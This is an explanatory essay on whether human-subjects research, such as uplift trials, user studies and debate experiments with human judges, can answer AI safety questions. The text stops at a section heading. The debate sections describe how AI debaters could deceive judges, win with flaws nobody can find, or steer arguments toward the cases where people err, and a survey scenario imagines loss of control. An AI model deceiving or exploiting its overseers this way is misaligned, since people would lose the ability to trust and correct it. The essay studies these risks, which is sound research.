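# Can research on human subjects answer the questions of AI safety?

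## Studying people and the questions AI safety asks

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm. Some researchers use the name narrowly, for the problem of keeping very capable systems under human control. Others use it broadly. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) include any effort to reduce harm from AI, whether immediate or long-term, physical or societal. In both senses the work is meant to protect people, but comparatively little of the published research is human-subjects research, which collects new data directly from people by experiment, survey, interview, fieldwork or workshop. Safety researchers disagree about whether more of it should be.

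Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), who surveyed researchers in the field about this for *Studying People to Study AI*, call it a paradox. Counts of the literature support them, though most of the counts are a few years old. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023. Most looked at a model's outputs in isolation, and evaluations of people interacting with a system were rare. For AI research as a whole, *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to read the proceedings of two major conferences from 2021 to 2023 and found that roughly 9% of the papers had collected original data from people.

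The neighbouring field of explainable AI, which develops ways to make a model's decisions understandable to people, looks even worse. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers and could confirm a test with people in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. They checked only papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human testing, so they probably missed some. But they point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the figure would be only 7%.

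None of this proves that anything has gone wrong. Engineers learn a lot about brakes without putting a driver in the car. Whether AI safety is in the same position depends on what researchers need to know and what counts as studying people.

### People as the object of study and people as a source of data

The Common Rule, the American federal regulation on research ethics, defines both "human subject" and "research". The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) describes a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it. An intervention changes something for the person or their surroundings, as when a researcher gives a patient a drug. Communication, such as a questionnaire, is enough to count as an interaction. Research means a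 systematic investigation designed to produce or contribute to generalisable knowledge.

Whether someone is a human subject depends largely on whether the data are about them. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, distinguish data about a person from data that merely come from a person. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online platforms. When they mark the nouns and verbs in a text so that a program can learn grammar, the data come from them but are about the text. Researchers often do this labelling themselves, and nobody thinks that a researcher who labels her own data is experimenting on herself. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a hired worker who does the same job is likewise helping with the research rather than being studied. If everyone who supplied information to a study counted as its subject, every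 laboratory assistant would be one too.

The same workers become objects of study when the analysis turns to them. If researchers ask one group to write questions about a passage, ask another to write questions that will fool a model, and then compare how the two groups went about it, they are studying the workers' behaviour. This can happen even after a dataset is published. Kaushik and colleagues describe teams that released crowdworkers' writing with anonymous worker labels, and a later team that trained a model to predict which worker had written what.

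Some university ethics boards reject the distinction between "about" and "from" and count almost any contact with people as human-subjects research. McKee also sees a strong case for treating crowdworkers as participants, because they would then have participants' protections. That argument concerns what researchers owe people, but the distinction is still the relevant one for judging what researchers learn about them.

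Two routine parts of AI development use people to improve or test a model, and a company can do a great deal of both while knowing very little about its users. In training from human feedback, hired raters compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers the raters preferred. Bo and colleagues call the rater a "training signal". In red-teaming, hired testers try to make a model misbehave and produce a list of its weak points. One could also study the testers, such as how long they needed and which skills helped, but Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure that a reliable causal estimate requires.

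### The main forms of research with people

In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers assign people to conditions by chance, say with and without a chatbot, and measure the same outcome in each group. Chance tends to spread age, skill and temperament evenly, so researchers can put a difference too large for luck down to the condition. What goes in is people's performance or behaviour under controlled conditions, and what comes out is an estimate of an average effect. AI safety has its own variety, the human uplift study, usually an RCT, which measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. (The name rather prejudges the answer, since access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse.)

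In a user study, researchers observe or test people using a system. They collect clicks, mistakes and the remarks of participants who think aloud, and learn how people use it, which may not be how its designers imagined. However, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) note in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that findings about one application often do not extend to another.

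Researchers use surveys to ask many people the same questions and summarise their answers as shares and averages. In interviews, they collect longer individual accounts, which include reasons, sequences of events and sometimes things the interviewer had not thought to ask about. In fieldwork, they watch people use a system in a workplace, such as a hospital ward or an office, to learn how it changes the institution's work, though their presence may disturb that work. Interviews and fieldwork are the usual tools of qualitative research, which analyses words, conduct and context to explain how and why something happens. Any of these methods can take an afternoon or follow the same people for a year. Researchers call studies that follow the same people over time longitudinal.

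Participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it help decide what it should do, has different origins. Its best-known early experiments took place in Scandinavian workplaces, where union members helped design the technology they would have to work with. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes today's projects as using workshops, role-play, scenarios and prototypes. Participants contribute their priorities and their knowledge of the setting, and the main product is a decision about the system. McKee stresses that the tradition puts no particular emphasis on general knowledge and focuses more on who holds power. The two aims can be combined, however. Psychiatry researchers, particularly in Britain, routinely involve patients in planning studies, and the record of a design workshop is also data about its participants.

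The analysis of chat logs is closely related to research on human subjects, but it falls outside the definition used here, which excludes records that people produced for other purposes because researchers collect nothing new from those people. Bo and colleagues use a broader definition that includes the analysis of social media posts. Logs show real behaviour on a scale that no laboratory can match, but on their own they rarely show what caused it.

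### Validity and statistical power

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot that gives medical advice makes its users safer, meaning that those with dangerous symptoms go to a doctor in time.

*Construct validity* is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. The researchers might score the chatbot on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks without human participants, such as the questions of a medical licensing exam. That measures what the chatbot knows. They might also ask users how satisfied they were, which measures whether the conversation was pleasant. Neither measures what a user with chest pain does after closing the app. It is easy to measure the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotyping that scored a model on its associations between pairs of words, including harmless pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". Ibrahim, Huang and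 colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, that tests of a model alone can measure its capabilities but not its impact on what people believe and do.

A study has *internal validity* if its design supports its claim about cause and effect. If researchers only compare people who use the chatbot with people who do not, the users may be younger or more anxious, and either could explain the difference in outcomes. Random assignment addresses this problem, but members of the control group may still use another chatbot at home without telling the researchers. A company may also update its model halfway through the study, so that early and late participants receive different treatments under the same name.

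*External validity* is whether a result holds for other people, settings, times and AI models. The volunteers in a trial may be students in a quiet room, reading about an invented chest pain on a card. A real user may be frightened and typing in a second language at two in the morning, and next year will be talking to a different model. Weidinger and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more contrived laboratory experiments give better insight into causes but support weaker claims about real use.

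*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Invented numbers show how quickly it runs out. Suppose that, without the chatbot, 10% of people with dangerous symptoms wrongly stay at home, and that the chatbot's soothing manner raises this to 13%. By the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is about

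n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. For 10% and 13% that comes to roughly 1,770 people per group. For a jump from 10% to 20% it would be under 200, because the difference enters the formula squared. A trial with 100 people per group would catch the doubling about half the time, and the smaller rise about one time in ten. If it found nothing, nobody could conclude that the chatbot was safe. Yet among a million people with dangerous symptoms, three extra percentage points are 30,000 who stay at home and should not.

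A large sample is no cure for the other problems. With 10,000 participants one can measure the wrong thing very precisely.

### How often something happens and how it happens

Suppose the big trial finds the rise from 10% to 13%. That would estimate how often people stay at home, but it would not explain why the extra three in every hundred did. They may have described their pain too mildly, stopped reading after the first reassuring sentence, or taken the chatbot's calm tone for a diagnosis. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and a dozen careful interviews might be enough to find the right one. Those interviews could not show how common the problem is, though. If four of twelve people stopped reading early, it does not follow that a third of all users do.

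Bo and colleagues argue that AI safety favours measuring the likelihood of harm and overlooks the methods needed to understand its mechanisms. The contrast is real, but it only partly matches the divide between quantitative and qualitative research, because experiments can also test mechanisms. For example, researchers could give half the participants a calm chatbot and half a brusque one to see whether tone affects the outcome. But someone must first suspect that tone matters, and such suspicions tend to come from watching people and listening to them.

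### Five kinds of question

The question determines which of these methods, if any, a safety researcher needs. Epistemic fit is how well a method can produce the kind of knowledge needed to answer a question. Most of the disputes concern five kinds of question.

1. What can people do with an AI system?
2. What does long use do to people?
3. Can people supervise AI?
4. Which outcomes count as harm, and to whom?
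5. How will systems that do not yet exist behave?

Uplift studies are well suited to measuring what people can do with an AI system. A benchmark may establish that a model can recite the steps of a dangerous procedure, but whether a novice can carry them out with the model's help depends on the novice as well as the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes measuring what a person and an AI system achieve together. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed distinguished how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would use it after a model's release and some years of practice. A trial can measure current use, but any estimate of later use is partly a forecast.

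Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate the effects of long use with an imagined student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, while the student's decisions and attachments slowly shift. Because no single reply contains the harm, researchers have to assess the student more than once to find it.

Supervision is a less obvious case. Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. Bo and colleagues class the human participants in this research with red-teamers, as parts of the test apparatus. That is fair when the aim is only to score a technique. But an oversight method can also fail because the person judging is tired, too trusting, or persuaded by a fluent wrong answer, and measuring how often that happens requires studying the people who judge.

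What counts as harm is partly a question of fact and partly one of value. Rauh and colleagues point out that every evaluation depends on someone's decision about which harms to test for and how to measure them. Surveys, interviews and participatory projects can show what people regard as harm and who bears it, including harms that no developer had listed. They cannot determine whether a majority is right, or how to weigh a small loss for many people against a serious one for a few.

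The remaining questions concern AI systems that nobody has built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that there is still too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how today's AI capabilities and tendencies would scale into a future loss of control. Human-subjects research can inform the human side of that problem, for example by measuring how readily people hand decisions over to a machine they have come to trust. But it cannot study the users of a system that does not exist, or show how such a system would behave when unobserved.

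## What AI safety researchers say about studying people

Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers what they would like to publish and what stops them, and interviewed 17. Counts of published papers don't show either of these things. The group included 32 technical researchers, who train, test and analyse models, and 26 sociotechnical researchers, from fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction. Another 25 worked on governance (policy, law and economics), and 10 were normative researchers, who work on philosophy and ethics. These labels are approximate, since 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area.

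Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks and the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Researchers who think talking to users is a waste of time have little reason to attend such a conference, and even less reason to volunteer for an interview on the subject. Only seven respondents worked in industry, and a third had two years' experience or less.

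The researchers, who have all run studies with people, concede that their interviewees probably favoured human research already. They infer that disciplines differ more than their measurements show. That is plausible, but the same bias weakens their other main conclusion, that experts broadly agree on the value of human research, because a sample with too few sceptics overstates agreement.

### What researchers do and what they would like to do

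Respondents rated how often they did human research, from "never" to "always", and whether they would incorporate it in their work, from "definitely not" to "definitely". They gave separate ratings for quantitative and qualitative research, laboratory and field studies, experiments and observation, and representative samples and particular communities. Bo and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 4 and subtracted the first rating from the second. The difference was positive in every discipline and for every pair of methods.

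Sociotechnical researchers did the most research on human subjects and wanted to do the most. Technical and governance researchers did less and wanted to do less, and the two groups differed little from each other. Respondents as a whole preferred studying people in the field to studying them in the laboratory, and this was their only clear preference among methods. They had no clear preference between quantitative and qualitative research, although researchers argue more about that choice.

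The gap between practice and aspiration is weaker evidence of an unmet desire to run studies with people than it appears, because the two scales measure different things. A researcher who thinks that one project in four needs a user study, and who runs one in exactly those projects, might answer 4 for aspiration and 1 for practice. That is a three-point gap, even though the researcher already runs every user study they think is needed. Respondents could also state an aspiration without saying which benchmark or proof they would give up to make room for the interviews. The evidence for a preference for field studies is stronger, at least on the first point, because it compares two answers on the same scale.

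There is independent evidence that researchers study people less often than their language suggests. Suh and colleagues read 237 papers on explainable AI whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "end-user evaluation", and 109 of them (46%) reported no study with people. In some of these papers, the researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no such study.

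### Four risks and the methods for studying them

Bo and colleagues also asked how useful particular methods would be for understanding and addressing four risks. In the first scenario, programmers who rely on AI coding assistants lose their skills. In the second, AI systems that work best in English drive smaller languages out of use. In the third, biased AI tools influence decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring. In the fourth, an AI develops its own goals, and humanity loses control and possibly goes extinct.

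The researchers had classed biased decisions and extinction as high risks and the other two as low. They had classed lost skills and biased decisions as present harms, and the other two as future ones. Respondents broadly agreed. They gave the high risks an average of 2.97 out of 4 and the low ones 2.27. Asked how likely it was that each harm had already appeared, they gave the present harms 2.86 and the future ones 1.60. (Extinction scored 1.26 on that question rather than zero, presumably because respondents had the early signs in mind.)

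Each scenario came with four methods, two that used people or records of their behaviour and two that did not. For biased decisions, for example, the first two were to test whether a transparency feature helps a human judge decide more fairly and to analyse how AI-assisted decisions had affected the people concerned. The other two were to build mathematical fairness constraints into the AI's training and to score the AI on benchmarks of social bias.

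To compare the disciplines, Bo and colleagues subtracted the usefulness ratings of the non-human methods from those of the human ones. They analysed this "usefulness gap" with a mixed-effects model, a regression that here allows each respondent a general leaning of their own. Its main estimates amount to

gap = 0.74 − 0.38 × (low risk) − 0.33 × (future harm) − 0.32 × (technical researcher) − 0.24 × (governance researcher)

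where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. Sociotechnical researchers are the reference group, and the other adjustments are for low-risk and future scenarios. On that coding, 0.74 is the gap for a sociotechnical researcher judging a serious harm that is already here. The governance figure could easily be chance (p = 0.084). Adding up the terms gives these predictions:

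| Scenario | Sociotechnical | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (high risk, present) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (high risk, future) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Lost programming skills (low risk, present) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Lost languages (low risk, future) | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

For the risk of extinction, the model predicts that a technical researcher will rate human methods 0.09 points above the alternatives, on a scale where the difference could be as large as 4, which amounts to indifference. For a sociotechnical researcher, it predicts a modest preference of 0.41 points. The advantage of human methods grows with the severity of the harm, although one might have expected respondents to reserve interviews and user studies for milder harms.

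But the extinction scenario is weak evidence about human-subjects research, because none of the methods it offered would study people. The two human options were to have expert red-teamers and evaluators test strategies against misalignment, and to interview teams that had deployed powerful systems about times when those systems behaved in concerning ways. Both use people as sources of information about the AI. The non-human options were computational tests for misaligned values and mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings to learn how it reaches its decisions. The list did not include an experiment on whether human overseers notice when a model deceives them, which a technical researcher could well want even while preferring interpretability to a deployment team's recollections.

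The same problem affects the estimates for risk and timing. The study used only four scenarios, each with its own methods, so its results cannot show whether respondents liked human methods less because a harm lay in the future or because they disliked the particular methods listed with it. The statistical model accounts for differences between respondents but not for chance in the choice of examples, so its small p-values do not guarantee that the pattern would hold for four other risks.

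Even a perfect survey would show only how useful researchers believe a method is, and they could be confident but wrong, as doctors once were about bloodletting. Judging whether a method is useful requires looking at what studies that used it have found, and whether anyone could have learned the same thing with fewer resources.

The other recent survey of safety experts cannot serve as a check either. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research by importance and tractability, and 53 rated at least one. The top five included tests of whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and tests for deception and persuasion. Persuasion would be hard to study for long without human subjects. But respondents rated topics rather than methods, and often only three or four people rated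 each topic. *Expert Survey* also left out "sociotechnical factors" by design, so most human research does not appear in the ranking.

### What gets in the way

Respondents to the survey by Bo and colleagues also rated, from 0 to 4, how severely various factors had affected their ability to do human research. Lack of time scored highest at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. Concerns about the research itself scored lower, at 1.3 for whether the methods fitted the research goal and 1.2 for whether human studies are robust or useful.

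Technical and sociotechnical researchers both rated doubts about usefulness at 1.1. Technical researchers gave higher ratings to uncertainty about how to carry out a human study (1.9 against 0.87), preference for existing data (1.7 against 0.71) and difficulty with ethics rules (1.6 against 0.67). Unfamiliarity with human research seems to hold technical researchers back more than doubts about its usefulness do.

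AI researchers' papers fit that explanation. McKee found that when researchers collected data from people for papers at two major AI conferences, only about 26% of the papers reported an independent ethics review and 17.5% reported obtaining consent. The researchers may have done more than they reported, but psychologists routinely report both.

Researchers who lack these skills could learn them from colleagues, but technical respondents collaborated across disciplines less than any other group in the survey. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also found limited collaboration between fields. It mapped co-authorship on 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. However, the division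 between safety and ethics only roughly matches the division between people who test models and people who study users. The two fields also overlap, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that used the vocabulary of both.

The barrier ratings also need some caution. The question applied only to people who had met obstacles in their human research, so researchers who had never wanted to run a user study may have skipped it or answered zero. Lack of time is partly a judgement of value, since people with no time for interviews have usually given priority to other work, perhaps rightly.

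Money is a harder constraint. One interviewee had fully planned a neuroscience experiment on people working with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Each figure comes from one person, and the ratio of more than 300 to 1 compares an expensive human study with a cheap computational one. A short online survey would cost far less.

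Human studies also take longer. One governance researcher thought a smaller study might take ten times as long if it involved fieldwork, which depends on building partnerships with the people and institutions involved. Another interviewee had to recruit several times after scammers posed as qualified participants. Interviewees who worked on health had trouble reaching medical specialists and patients. A third interviewee described a colleague in the middle of a large human study who just wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work produces a good result.

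Some of the obstacles involved supervisors and colleagues. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared only about benchmarks and building more capable AI planned to "shoehorn in" the human questions while making the thesis look like an ordinary AI thesis. A theorist avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as women's work. In the survey, worry about careers scored only 0.93 on average, so such pressures probably affect a few people strongly and most people hardly at all.

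### The interviewees' reasons

Several interviewees valued human research because technical researchers tend to take for granted what they most need to know. One technical researcher said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and that their own work had assumed someone else had done it. Another wanted indicators of human disempowerment, since it is unclear when a technology stops increasing people's control over their lives and starts reducing it. Governance researchers complained that they have very little evidence of how AI affects people, and that the studies needed for AI policy do not exist yet. A sociotechnical researcher admitted to trying "very hard to avoid humans", but found that some questions could only be answered by studying them.

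The most common complaint on the other side was about the quality of the studies. One governance researcher called the existing randomised trials of people working with AI badly designed and poorly controlled. People who run uplift studies share this worry. A normative researcher objected to the way studies define and measure trust. The human evaluations that Suh and colleagues found in explainable AI support the complaint about quality. Many asked participants only whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one, and 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Bo and colleagues themselves warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include participants for show.

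One interviewee said that developers update models too often for researchers to test every version with people. Another thought that simulation might be a better way to study effects on large populations. Others found human data messy or thought that working with it brought little prestige. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers.

If existing trials are badly designed, researchers can design better ones, as several of the critics wanted. But better design will not help much if models change faster than anyone can study their users.

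Rauh and colleagues suggest a less principled reason for the shortage of human studies, which is that AI practitioners know automated benchmarks well and like them. They also point out that many published safety tests accompanied the launch of a new model, when developers mostly report what the model can do. On this account, habit and the timing of launches were enough to cause the shortage without anyone deciding against studying people.

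AI safety researchers hold three views on studying people. The first is that questions about safety are largely questions about people, so researchers who test a model without its users miss much of what determines whether it does harm. The second is that human studies are too slow and test the wrong systems, since volunteers can only use today's models and the gravest dangers may come from later ones. The third is that research with people is worthwhile but relies too heavily on experiments, and should give more weight to interviews, fieldwork and participation. Many researchers hold parts of more than one view. Researchers who hold the second view are probably the ones Bo and colleagues reached least, and the strongest arguments for it come from other sources.

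## The case that safety questions are questions about people

Two groups of researchers have argued that AI safety depends on facts about people. One works on alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want, and focuses on the people who train and supervise a model. The other evaluates harm and focuses on the people who use the model.

### Learning from fallible judges

The best-known statement of the alignment argument is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Askell, who were then at OpenAI. It starts from the premise that nobody can write human values down as a set of simple rules. People often judge a case correctly without being able to say what rule they followed. Values are also hard to separate from facts. A system can apply a rule that mentions gender only if it can recognise gender, and commercial classifiers with an error rate of 1% on white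 men failed on Black women up to 34% of the time.

Developers therefore have to learn values from people's judgements of particular cases, which is the second premise. In training from human feedback, they train one model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then train the AI to produce answers that this model scores highly.

The third premise is that these judgements are unreliable. People have biases, and they may lack the knowledge a question requires. Deciding whether an injury was malpractice, for example, takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system for a city, need more thought than one person can give them. People's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. In its 2019 announcement of the paper, OpenAI gave the example that people's view of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question contains the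 word "morally".

Finally, Irving and Askell expect the problem to get worse as AI improves. A system trained on human approval may have no standard of truth apart from what people call a good answer. Even without any intention to deceive, it earns the same approval for a wrong answer as for a right one if nobody notices the error.

If all four premises hold, whether a training method works depends partly on how real people behave when they take part in it. Irving and Askell think that only experiments can show this. The argument does not cover safety work that does not rely on human judgement, such as a mathematical proof that a program cannot overwrite a certain file. Experiments may also not be the only source of evidence, since psychologists already know a good deal about bias and theorists can find some flaws on paper. But a developer cannot learn from a list of known biases whether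 a new training method will correct them or exploit them.

### Debate and the quality of its judges

Irving and Askell apply the argument to debate, a scalable oversight method in which two AI systems defend rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. In their example, the systems argue over where the judge should go on holiday. One rules out Bali because the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who knew neither fact can now choose sensibly. Developers train both systems only to win, hoping that the most convincing argument is also the true one.

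Whether that hope is justified depends on the judge. Someone who gives up a bias once it is pointed out may reach better verdicts than they could alone, but someone who enjoys having the bias confirmed will reward the debater who confirms it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves people's judgement above some threshold of ability and worsens it below that threshold, though they call this only an intuition.

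Such a threshold can be sharp, as in the majority votes they mention in connection with teams of judges. If 101 judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each judge is right 40% of the time. Judges who share a bias do not err independently, so adding more of them may not help much.

Irving and Askell want experiments to find out whether a person picked at random is a good enough judge, whether good judges can be identified, and whether training improves judges. They also ask whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. If it doesn't, debate will be of little use, because it is meant to settle questions for which there is no other source of truth. They take as their model the forecasting research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found amateurs who predicted world events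 better than many professionals and kept it up for years. Brief training also improved ordinary forecasters for a year or more. Similar research might find or train "superjudges".

### Letting people play the machines

In 2019, no AI could hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and Askell proposed having two people play the AI debaters. This resembles what researchers in human-computer interaction call a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a person secretly plays the machine, except that here everyone knows the debaters are human. The experiment requires no AI or expertise in machine learning.

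A debate experiment with human participants is still hard to design. The experimenters must know the right answer to score the judge, the judge must not know it, and the debaters must know more than the judge. In an early prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and one of them lied about it. They could draw rectangles to show where they claimed an ear or a paw was. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel, which was the only evidence that could not be false.

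The honest debater won most of these informal games. However, a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details about a cat that quickly. An AI might not struggle, so the honest debaters may have won only because people are bad at lying.

Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. In one, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest expert didn't notice and so didn't correct the mistake, and the judge chose the liar. For the next debate they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge who saw it picked the honest side. Two informal debates can't show how accurate judges are in general, but the first exposed a fault in the procedure that couldn't have been predicted from the expert's knowledge or the layperson's intelligence.

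Their main worry is that a method will pass an experiment and later fail. They trust negative results more, since they expect alignment to be harder with more advanced systems. They also hope comparisons will hold up longer than absolute results. For example, a finding that one form of debate works better than another may still hold when a finding that judges are right 90% of the time no longer does.

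### What capable models change

The original reason for using human debaters mostly no longer applies, since models can now argue about almost anything. Irving thinks it still applies in part. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he said that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, while people can keep going for hours. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a 2025 research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, also includes a role for human participants where models cannot yet carry out an oversight method. Such cases will become rarer with each new model. People were also never very good substitutes for debaters of superhuman ability.

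The human judge, on the other hand, was never a substitute for an AI. Better models improve experiments on judges because they can serve as debaters that lie fluently, without giving themselves away by hesitating. So capable models remove most of the reason to have people imitate AI, and they make it easier to study how people judge it.

Irving and Askell's argument may be harder to defend if AI takes over the judging too. In the same interview, Irving said the leading companies' plans rely partly on models that supervise themselves. People would then judge at fewer points in the process, but their errors could still matter a great deal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan to have AI agents do alignment research. Much of that research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement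 is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the mistakes left after optimisation tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Studying the reviewers would help to show where those mistakes are.

Theorists need facts about people as well. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), researchers at the same British institute sketch a form of debate that tolerates human error as long as

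Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from μ

where H(x) is a person's answer to question x, μ describes how often each question comes up, and ε is the highest acceptable error rate. They want assumptions about people that are "verifiable via experiment". A reader objected that nobody can measure ε for questions whose answers are unknown. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers to compare against, which is a partial solution at best.

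The choice of μ may cause more trouble than ε. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions. Training a debater to win rewards it for finding that 1% and steering the argument towards it, so the judge could be wrong most of the time. Testing judges on ordinary questions would not reveal this. Researchers have to test people on the questions a skilled opponent would choose, which capable models can now help find.

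### Harms that a test of the model cannot show

Researchers who evaluate harm reach a similar conclusion without relying on any particular training method. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues separate three layers of testing. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model states falsehoods. A human interaction test measures whether people believe those falsehoods, which may depend on who the people are and how the application labels its output. A study of systemic impact examines what happens to public knowledge when millions of people use the model, and whether fact-checkers and other institutions limit the damage.

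The framework borrows from system safety, a branch of engineering that grew out of dissatisfaction with testing parts one at a time. That approach suited hazardous materials in controlled settings, but it works less well where software and people interact freely, because components that each pass their tests can still cause an accident together. Capability tests are therefore "critical, but insufficient". For example, testing brakes alone will not show whether drivers with excellent brakes follow the car in front more closely.

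Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, give the shares of existing safety evaluations at each layer as 85.6% for capability, 9.1% for human interaction and 5.3% for systemic impact. The collection covered what the researchers and their reviewers knew of by October 2023. What appears to be the latest comparable count, by Rauh and colleagues, used a systematic search but extends the period by only two months. It found the same imbalance, though tests of human interaction and systemic impact were more common for some risks, such as the loss of personal autonomy. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* is more recent, but it surveys only benchmarks and so cannot update the shares. (It did find that 66% of 210 benchmarks never stated which risk they were supposed to reveal.)

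These shares are only a rough guide to how much researchers study people. Benchmarks are cheap to make, so they would outnumber trials even in a field with sensible priorities. And some evaluations involve people only as judges of a model's output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* cites one such test, in which Google asked experts to judge whether its Gemini models accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

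Ibrahim and colleagues go further and argue that some harms exist only in the exchange between a person and a system. They find three faults in standard tests. Most tests assess single replies, but a slight bias repeated over many conversations may change how a manager hires. Most also assume one universal user, but studies have found that models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user appears to be. The third fault is poor construct validity, since a researcher can show that a reply contains manipulative language without learning whether it manipulated anyone.

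Developers could fix much of the first two faults without recruiting participants, by writing longer test conversations and varying the imagined user. Only the last fault requires human experiments.

Even so, Ibrahim and colleagues think controlled studies of people are too expensive and artificial for broad screening, and better suited to testing specific hypotheses. Once an experiment has linked a model's behaviour to an effect on users, researchers may be able to test for that behaviour automatically, so a few good human studies could justify many cheap tests.

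### Which social scientists?

Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, objected in 2022 to the common practice of citing Irving and Askell's title as if it settled the value of social science in general. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, posted on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), Gates argued that the paper described a much narrower job, for someone with roughly a doctorate's worth of experience running human experiments who could also program and work with machine learning researchers. Gates estimated that there were between zero and two such openings a year. One applicant for a job of this kind at DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not human subjects.

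Gates is right about the method. Irving and Askell asked for people who design rigorous experiments, and their paper offers little support to anyone who wants more interviews or fieldwork. But they sought a wider range of people than Gates suggests. They listed economics, political science and law as useful fields, and said the human-only experiments required no background in machine learning. The number of vacancies also measures what employers were willing to pay for in 2022, which may differ from what the field needed, as Gates acknowledged.

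Rauh and colleagues, who work on evaluating harms, recommend ethnography and qualitative studies of how people relate to AI, alongside experiments. A laboratory could follow all of Irving and Askell's advice without hiring anyone who does ethnography or qualitative research.

### What the view predicts

If safety questions are largely questions about people, some models that pass tests without people should still harm their users, and some oversight methods that seem sound in theory should fail with real judges. Trials can check the first prediction by scoring a model alone and then scoring the people who use it. If the two scores reliably ranked models in the same order, most of the case for testing users would disappear.

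If this view is right, experiments on people should also change what researchers and companies do. Debate is one example. Irving told 80,000 Hours that in trials with human debaters at OpenAI, a liar could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, and theorists have since been designing new forms of debate to avoid the problem. It is harder to find out whether such results affect product releases. Ibrahim and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, complain that outsiders know too little about how AI companies and governments use evaluation results in their decisions.

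## The case that human studies are too slow and test the wrong systems

Studies of people may have little influence on product releases partly because they finish after the product is out. Sceptics about human-subjects research have other objections too, but hardly anyone has published the whole case. Its parts are scattered across writing on policy, oversight and testing, and some come from researchers who run human studies themselves. Together they make four arguments: models change too fast, the most dangerous systems don't exist yet, some dangers lie in the AI rather than in its users, and waiting for proof of harm means acting too late.

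### Models change faster than studies finish

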